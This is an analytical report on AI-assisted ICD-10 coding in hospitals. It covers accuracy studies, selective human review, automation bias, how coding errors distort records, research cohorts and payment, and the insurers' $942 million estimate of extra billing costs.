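*AI vs Human Coding in DRG Severity*, a poster by Heirman, Kolh and Ittoo from the university hospital in Liège, Belgium, covers 18,515 hospital stays in 2025. Human coders and a commercial program, Solventum 360, each assigned ICD-10 codes to the stays. The researchers then used each set of codes to sort the stays into diagnosis-related groups, which help determine a hospital's funding. Each stay also received a severity level, which additional diagnoses can raise.

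The two sets of codes put 10,312 stays (56%) in the same group. This percentage could overstate the agreement on individual codes, because different codes can lead to the same group. It also doesn't show which coder was right when the groups differed, and the poster doesn't report how often two human coders would have agreed.

Twenty-five professional coders reviewed 2,563 hospital stays in which the program's codes gave a higher severity level. They found that many of the extra diagnoses were real, but the poster doesn't give the number, so the program's error rate on these stays is unknown.

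The selection also favoured the software, because a stay went to review only if the program's codes gave a higher severity than the human coders' codes. Suppose the program and the human coders each missed an important diagnosis in 1,000 different stays. Each omission would lower the severity, so the reviewers would find all 1,000 human omissions and none of the program's.

Heirman and colleagues also estimate that the additional diagnoses would justify 15% more hospital capacity, or 7.67 beds. That percentage can't refer to all the stays, because 7.67 beds is 15% of only about 51, and 18,515 stays of the average length on the poster would fill more than 290. They conclude that neither the program nor human coding is sufficient alone. The review supports that conclusion about human coding, but a fair comparison would also need a random sample of stays, including those where the program gave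 a lower severity.

### Choosing which records to check

Hospitals could save more time if people checked only the records that software is likely to get wrong. Some national statistics offices already divide death certificates this way, with software coding the straightforward ones and people coding those it can't process. However, death certificates are much shorter than hospital records, and the approach works only if the software can identify its likely errors.

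Chen, Hsu and Chen (2026), in *Revenue-sensitive evaluation of AI-assisted ICD-10-CM coding and human-AI collaboration*, simulated human review of automated coding with American hospital records. Their best program had an F1 of 0.59 without review. They then calculated what the F1 would be if a person corrected every error in some of the records, selecting those records in three ways.

| Share of records reviewed | Chosen at random | Chosen by the program's confidence | Chosen by estimated payment risk |
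|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| 20% | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 |

When people checked a fifth of the records, using the program's confidence to choose them was no better than choosing at random. The program's confidence in individual codes was well calibrated, so codes it rated 80% likely were right about 80% of the time. But each record involves a decision on nearly 8,000 possible codes, most of which the program can easily rule out, so good calibration across all of them doesn't mean it can pick out the records with the most mistakes.

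The payment-risk method did better. It adds up the likely errors in a record and gives more weight to codes that usually occur in expensive stays. It therefore probably selects records with many codes, where a reviewer has the most to correct. Such records take longer to check, so reviewing the selected 20% of records could take well over 20% of the time needed to review them all.

The simulation also assumed perfect reviewers. If they failed to correct 30% of the errors, reviewing a fifth of the records would give an F1 of 0.70 instead of 0.74. Neither figure accounts for new mistakes by reviewers, such as those Gao and colleagues' interns seem to have made.

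### Accepting wrong suggestions

Human review also depends on reviewers noticing when the software is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated advice despite contrary evidence. No experiment seems to have measured it in clinical coders, so the best evidence comes from other medical work.

*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

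| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience reduced the effect but didn't eliminate it. The radiologists may have been less careful than they would be with real patients, and the researchers had deliberately encouraged them to trust the suggestions.

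Pathologists were much harder to mislead in another experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026). They showed automation bias in about 7% of cases and were reluctant to accept any suggestion that contradicted their first assessment, even a correct one. The bias was no more frequent under time pressure, but there were too few cases to rule out an increase.

People may be less likely to accept wrong suggestions if they form their own opinion first. A hospital could require coders to choose their own codes before seeing the software's, but they would then do all the usual work and save little or no time. Showing the suggestions first saves effort partly because coders don't have to think through every code from the beginning, which also makes a wrong suggestion easy to accept.

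The coding studies offer some indirect evidence that users don't accept every suggestion. Clinicians using MiADE rejected 78% of its suggestions at first. In the Taiwanese trial, HAN would probably have scored well above 0.22 if coders had saved its suggestions whenever they used it. But these suggestions were often obviously irrelevant or wrong, and a plausible error, such as the code for the right knee instead of the left, is much harder to notice.

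*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* cites evidence that people rely more on highly accurate systems and are then less able to catch the remaining errors. A hospital therefore can't assume that its coders will catch the same share of the software's errors after an upgrade, though total errors may still fall.

Training people and prompting them to check have done little to reduce automation bias. In some experiments, people followed automated advice even after looking at information that contradicted it. Highlighting the words behind a suggested code may not solve the problem either. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) warns that explanations can themselves lead coders to trust software too much. A hospital could measure the problem by occasionally inserting a wrong code among the suggestions, counting how often coders accept it, and removing it before it reaches the patient's record.

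## What coding errors do to records, research and payment

How much a wrong code matters depends on who uses it. A single error may mislead a doctor, who reads one patient's record at a time. A researcher uses thousands of records at once, where some errors cancel out and others accumulate. Most codes don't affect a hospital's finances, but a few change the price of a whole stay.

### Patient records

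The 100 Salford letters yielded 708 lines, or about seven each. The panel there judged 12% of the software's code sets unacceptable, compared with 2% of the doctors'. If errors on different lines are independent, the chance that a letter contains at least one is:

1 − (1 − error rate)^7

A hospital that filed the software's codes unchecked would put at least one unacceptable code into 59% of its letters (1 − 0.88^7). For the doctors' codes, the figure would be 13% (1 − 0.98^7). That calculation rounds the doctors' error rate down to 2%. The panel rejected five of their 204 code sets, or about 2.5%, which would affect 16% of letters.

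Independence is only an approximation, because errors cluster. One doctor may habitually put three diagnoses on a line or use an abbreviation that the software misreads, causing several errors in a single letter. Clustering leaves the average number of bad code sets per letter unchanged at 7 × 0.12, or 0.84, but concentrates them in fewer letters. If the software failed on 4% of lines in half the letters and 20% in the other half, 52% of letters would contain an error instead of 59%. In the most extreme case, only 12% of letters would contain any errors, and every code in them would be wrong. Del-Pinto and colleagues didn't publish which lines came from the same letter, so the true figure is unknown. Longer letters are also more likely to contain an error. At 12% per line, the chance is 32% for a letter with three diagnoses and 78% for one with 12.

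Errors also repeat, because clinics often copy a patient's diagnosis list from one letter to the next and a dictionary program will make the same mistake each time. After five appointments, the record holds the same error five times, and a reader could take the repetition as confirmation.

The harm depends on the kind of error. Coding colitis as "disorder of colon" is vague, but a doctor can find the diagnosis in the letter. Concept Tagger made a more dangerous error when it gave a heart attack patient a false code for reactive airway disease. Doctors often prescribe beta blockers after a heart attack but are wary of them in people with asthma, so the false code could trigger a warning against a drug the patient needs.

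### Searching for patients with a disease

Researchers often use codes to assemble a cohort, a group of patients with the disease they want to study. The quality of the cohort depends on the search's sensitivity and false-positive rate. Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of patients with the disease whom the search finds. The false-positive rate is the share of patients without the disease whom it wrongly includes. The table shows the results for 100,000 patients with a sensitivity of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.5%.

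| Patients who have the disease | Real cases found | False cases | Share of the cohort with the disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 (10%) | 9,000 | 450 | 95% |
| 1,000 (1%) | 900 | 495 | 65% |
| 100 (0.1%) | 90 | 500 | 15% |

The software performs equally well in all three rows. The rare disease's cohort is mostly false because 99,900 people don't have the disease, and the half a percent wrongly coded as having it outnumber the real cases in the cohort by more than five to one. For half of the cohort to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.09%, or about one in 1,100 patients without the disease.

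The false-positive rate for a disease depends on how often text about something else is given that disease's code. An overall error rate such as Salford's 12% can't be used in its place, because the errors are spread over many codes. If doctors had used "RAD" to mean a coronary artery in the records of 500 of the 100,000 patients, a program that always misread it as reactive airway disease would add 500 false cases of that disease and few or none of most other conditions.

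False cases also change what the researchers find. Suppose 30% of people with either disease go into hospital within a year, compared with 10% of everyone else, so the true risk is three times as high. The risk would appear to be 2.8 times as high in the cohort for the common disease, but only 1.3 times as high in the cohort for the rare one, and a researcher might dismiss so small a difference.

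A standard formula corrects a disease count when both rates are known:

true prevalence = (share coded − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

For the rare disease, the software assigns the code to 0.59% of patients, and the formula returns the true prevalence of 0.1%. But if a validation study had estimated the false-positive rate at 0.4% instead of 0.5%, the formula would return 0.21%, more than double the true figure. Very few validation studies are large enough to distinguish 0.4% from 0.5%.

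Checking the records of the patients in the cohort is more reliable. For the rare disease, someone would have to read about 590 records to remove the false cases, which is far less work than coding 100,000 patients by hand. This check would not find the ten patients whom the search missed.

### Random and systematic errors

An error is random if it is unrelated to the patient's clinic, doctor, treatment or year. If software misses a random tenth of cases, every clinic's count is about 10% too low, but comparisons between clinics remain fair, and more data makes them more precise. Randomly recording cases that don't exist is worse, because it makes real differences look smaller, and a larger sample doesn't correct this. It doesn't usually create false differences.

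Systematic coding errors can create false differences between groups of patients. Suppose 2% of patients at each of two clinics have shoulder tendinitis. The software catches 95% of cases at the first clinic, where doctors write "tendinitis", but only half at the second, where they write "tendonitis". With 1,000 patients at each clinic, the counts would be 19 and 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. With 50,000 at each, they would be 950 and 500, and a researcher would confidently report that the condition is almost twice as common at the first clinic. A hospital that updated its software's dictionary halfway through a study would create a similar false trend over time.

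Death certificates provide the closest real evidence. In France, software coded 80% of them in the early 2000s, using American decision tables to make the results comparable with other countries', according to *Using vital statistics to estimate the population-level impact of osteoporotic fractures*. Under the ICD rules then, the software recorded the mechanism of a fracture, such as a fall, as the underlying cause of death and the broken bone only as an additional cause. Counting only underlying causes would have missed deaths from hip fractures, even if every certificate was coded correctly.

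Human coders make systematic errors too. In *A Deep Artificial Neural Network−Based Model*, Falissard, Morgand and colleagues (2020) warn that differences in coding between places severely impair international comparisons of death statistics. People still did most of the coding then. A single program used everywhere would at least make the same mistakes in each country, although it would still code some countries' wording more accurately than others'.

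Doctors may also word death certificates differently under the pressure of a crisis, and coding errors that appear only during an epidemic would distort the figures when officials most need them. *Real-Time Classification of Causes of Death Using AI* compares a Portuguese program, AUTOCOD, with human coders on certificates from 2016 to 2019, including periods of unusually high mortality. The program had already proved accurate in normal periods.

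Software that codes the text of a diagnosis accurately can still produce inaccurate statistics. In *Machine learning for automated cause-of-death classification from 2021 to 2022 in Korea*, the software coded written causes of death with 80% accuracy and picked the provisional underlying cause with 95% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 63% for the final underlying cause, which officials decide with the help of administrative data.

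These studies measure whether the codes are right. No study seems to have run the same medical analysis with both automated and human codes for the same free-text diagnoses to see whether the conclusions change.

### The $942 million estimate

American insurers usually pay for hospital stays by diagnosis-related group, so adding a secondary diagnosis can raise the price. On 24 September 2026, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association published an estimate that more complex inpatient billing had cost its 31 member companies, which insure more than 100 million people, an extra $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023 (Niasse, 2026, *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs*). Secondary diagnoses accounted for $653 million of this.

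The association blames AI tools that search patients' records for further conditions, and ambient scribes, which listen to consultations and draft the notes. Its main evidence is that diagnoses rose but treatment didn't. Among patients having major bowel surgery, recorded cases of partial intestinal blockage rose 55% and those of acid overload rose 33% between early 2023 and late 2025. Anaemia diagnoses also rose, but blood transfusions did not.

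The American Hospital Association replied that the analysis "lacks the context needed" to assess the tools, and that patients are older and more complex, according to Bot Mutiny's *BCBSA* (2026), a summary of news reports. The association also accused insurers of using automation to cut and deny payments. Both sides have a financial interest in the dispute, since it concerns money that insurers pay to hospitals. The insurers' representatives also made more limited claims than those in the headlines. Luke Chalker, a senior vice president at Blue Cross Blue Shield, said that several factors contribute to the increase. In *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*, Muoio (2026) quotes Razia Hashmi, Blue Cross Blue Shield's vice president of clinical affairs, as accepting that there may be "an element of correct coding". Hashmi thought upcoding, or billing for more serious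 illness than the record supports, was more likely.

The American Hospital Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026), published a month before the estimate, sets out the hospitals' case. One of its arguments is that simpler care has moved to outpatient clinics, which could raise the share of complex stays without any change in coding. If a hospital has 50 complex and 50 simple stays, and ten of the simple ones move to a clinic, the complex share rises from 50% to 56%. A weaker argument is that the case-mix index, which the association calls a standard measure of how sick patients are, rose about 5% between 2019 and 2024. Hospitals calculate that index from the payment groups, which are based on the codes, so overcoding would raise it too.

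### What claims can and can't show

*Rising Coding Intensity and Its Impact on Health Care Affordability* (Wennberg, Fressin and colleagues, 2026), an earlier analysis by the insurers, describes their method in more detail. They used inpatient claims from April 2022 to March 2025, limited to payment groups with more than one level of severity. They calculated what the later stays would have cost if the share of complex cases had stayed at its earlier level, and treated the difference from the actual cost as the cost of more intensive coding. This removes the effect of rising prices, but it counts a genuine increase in sick patients as a change in coding.

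The share of complex stays rose from 46.8% to 59.8% in the tenth of hospitals where it grew most, and from 51.2% to 55.4% in the rest. The outpatient shift could explain a rise of four percentage points, but it is hard to see why it would affect a few hospitals three times as much as the others. Part of the difference, however, arises because the researchers chose the first group for its growth.

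The clearest example is anaemia after childbirth, where a shift to outpatient care is an unlikely explanation.

| Share of maternity stays | Early 2022 | Early 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Fast-growing hospitals, anaemia coded | 4.0% | 12.3% |
| Fast-growing hospitals, transfusion given | 0.8% | 1.2% |
| Other hospitals, anaemia coded | 7.9% | 8.2% |
| Other hospitals, transfusion given | 1.1% | 1.1% |

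The fast-growing hospitals began with half the anaemia rate of the others, so they may have been under-recording anaemia. But they ended with a rate 50% higher than the others, which catching up alone would not explain unless the other hospitals were under-recording it too. The transfusion figures are weaker evidence than Wennberg and colleagues suggest. Even in 2022, at least four in five patients with the code at the fast-growing hospitals had no transfusion. If a hospital starts to record milder cases, its coded anaemia will rise without a rise in transfusions, even if every new diagnosis is real.

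Three women could have identical claims that list anaemia and no transfusion. The first lost a lot of blood and recovered with iron treatment, and a few years ago her hospital would have failed to code the anaemia. The second had one slightly low blood result that no doctor acted on. The third had a normal result. Only the first claim reflects fuller recording of a condition that affected care, and someone would have to read the blood results and doctors' notes to tell the three apart.

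One Blue Cross company did this at a hospital system that was among the largest outliers. The system coded anaemia in 2.9% of maternity stays in 2022 and 23.5% in 2024. Fewer than 20% of the audited cases met clinical criteria for the diagnosis. This is the best evidence of overcoding in the dispute, but it comes from an insurer's audit of one extreme case, and the published account gives neither the criteria nor the number of records. If the audited cases were typical, fewer than 4.7% of stays in 2024 had a valid anaemia code. That could still be more than the 2.9% coded in 2022, so the system may have added some valid codes along with many invalid ones.

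Even false codes wouldn't prove that AI was responsible. Claims don't record what software a hospital used, and Wennberg and colleagues infer the link to AI from timing and companies' announcements. They also cite studies that found a similar drift towards complex billing in 2012–2016 and 2014–2019, before hospitals had generative AI. Human reviewers can also cause a sudden jump. RACmonitor's *Insight into a Payer's Perspective* points out that documentation staff commonly find anaemia from blood loss when they review births, and that not all hospitals have them do so. In its claims, a hospital that began such reviews in 2023 would look like one that had bought AI.

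Other evidence makes it plausible that the tools raise revenue but doesn't show whether the extra codes are wrong. *AI scribes, billing tools drive up healthcare costs* (Bruce, 2026) describes a report from the Peterson Health Technology Institute in which one health system earned $1,004 more per provider each month. After the March analysis, HFMA (2026), an American association for healthcare finance staff, quoted an expert on the hospitals' side who attributed the increase to more accurate documentation. In Liège, too, reviewers found that many of a program's extra diagnoses were real. Christopher Whaley, an economist at Brown University, said in comments reported by Bot Mutiny that many of the new diagnoses are legitimate, but that some conditions "clinically just don't really matter" and still raise the payment. According to *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing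 companies disagree* (LaPointe, 2026), the makers of the tools blame the billing system instead of AI.

Auditors can find unsupported codes when they have the records. In an audit covering 2018 and 2019, HHS OIG, the inspector general of the US health department, checked diagnosis codes from Blue Cross and Blue Shield of Alabama, an insurer that the government pays more for sicker members. Records failed to support the diagnoses in 247 of 271 sampled years of patients' cover (91%). The auditors had picked codes with a high risk of error, so this rate is weak evidence about coding in general. To measure the effect of AI, auditors would need random samples of hospital stays from before and after hospitals adopted it, plus stays from hospitals that didn't. They would have to look for missing diagnoses as well as unsupported ones.

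The total cost is equally uncertain. In March, the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* put extra spending nationwide at about $2.3 billion, including $663 million for inpatients. The September figure covers only the association's own companies and a partly different period, so the two can't be added.

### Sending uncertain codes to a person

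Selective review can reduce these errors without a person checking every code. The software gives each code a confidence score. The hospital accepts codes that score above a chosen threshold and sends the rest to a person for review.

This works if the scores are informative. The following example uses an invented, well-calibrated program that, like the software at Salford, gets 12% of lines wrong.

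| Confidence | Lines | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 10 |
| 90% | 250 | 25 |
| 80% | 150 | 30 |
| 45% | 100 | 55 |

The table shows the hospital's options if reviewers leave or introduce errors on 2% of the lines they check. The last column assumes seven lines per letter and independent errors, as before.

| Lines a person checks | Software errors left | Reviewers' errors | Total | Letters with an error |
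|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 120 | 0 | 120 | 59% |
| 100 | 65 | 2 | 67 | 38% |
| 250 | 35 | 5 | 40 | 25% |
| 500 | 10 | 10 | 20 | 13% |
| All 1,000 | 0 | 20 | 20 | 13% |

The first 100 checks remove 53 errors, and the last 500 remove none because the software is as accurate as the reviewers on those lines. In practice, checking would probably remove fewer errors, because the lines that software miscodes are often hard for people too, and reviewers' error rate on the hardest lines is likely to exceed 2%.

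If the program were overconfident, the plan would leave more errors than expected. If it were right on only 90% of the lines it rated at 98%, those lines would contain 50 errors instead of ten. A hospital that checked the other half would be left with 60 errors when it expected 20. The hospital could discover this by checking a random sample of 100 accepted codes, which would contain about ten errors instead of two.

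No study published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have tested whether current language models are calibrated when they code diagnoses. The closest is a simulation by Chen and colleagues, in which well-calibrated confidence scores were little help in choosing which records to review. Evidence from related tasks suggests that a model's stated confidence is a poor guide to its errors. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) tested software that works out which course of cancer treatment a patient is receiving. A separately calibrated score closely tracked the errors left among unreviewed patients, but estimates based on the model's own confidence were too high. Reviewers using those estimates would have had to check 84% of patients before the estimated error fell below 5%, when the actual error was already below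 5% after about 63%.

Confidence thresholds don't transfer between models either. *Agreement Is Not Quality* (2026) examined models that label educational material. Claude Opus's labels agreed with the reference 54 percentage points more often when its confidence was high. GPT-4o's confidence was also informative, but it never went above 0.9, so a threshold of 0.9 would have sent all its labels to a person.

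*Unlocking Historical Clinical Trial Data with ALIGN* (2024) describes a system that assigns drug codes and measures its uncertainty by how widely its answers are spread over different codes. In a simulation, having people review the most uncertain codes raised accuracy more than having them review random ones, and human review helped most with uncommon codes.

The same researchers describe conformal prediction, which produces a set of possible codes instead of a single score. The developer takes lines with known codes, scores how poorly each correct code fits its line, and finds the cut-off that includes, say, 90% of the correct codes. For a new line, the program lists every code within the cut-off. A hospital could accept the code when the list has only one, and send longer lists to a coder. About 90% of the lists will contain the right code, provided the new lines resemble the ones used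 to set the cut-off. *OmniMed-Jev* (2026), a paper on confidence in medical AI, cites evidence that this guarantee weakens when the data change, as they would if a hospital used a cut-off set on data from elsewhere.

A model that is well calibrated overall can still be poorly calibrated for rare conditions. According to research summarised in *OmniMed-Jev*, letting such a model withhold uncertain answers can harm patients with under-represented conditions. A small number of false codes also does the most damage to a research cohort when the disease is rare. A hospital could set a stricter threshold for these conditions or, because there are few cases, check every one. Hospitals also need to consider how a withheld answer affects reviewers. In an experiment cited in the same paper, clinicians who learned that a model had declined to answer missed more diagnoses than clinicians working without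 a model.
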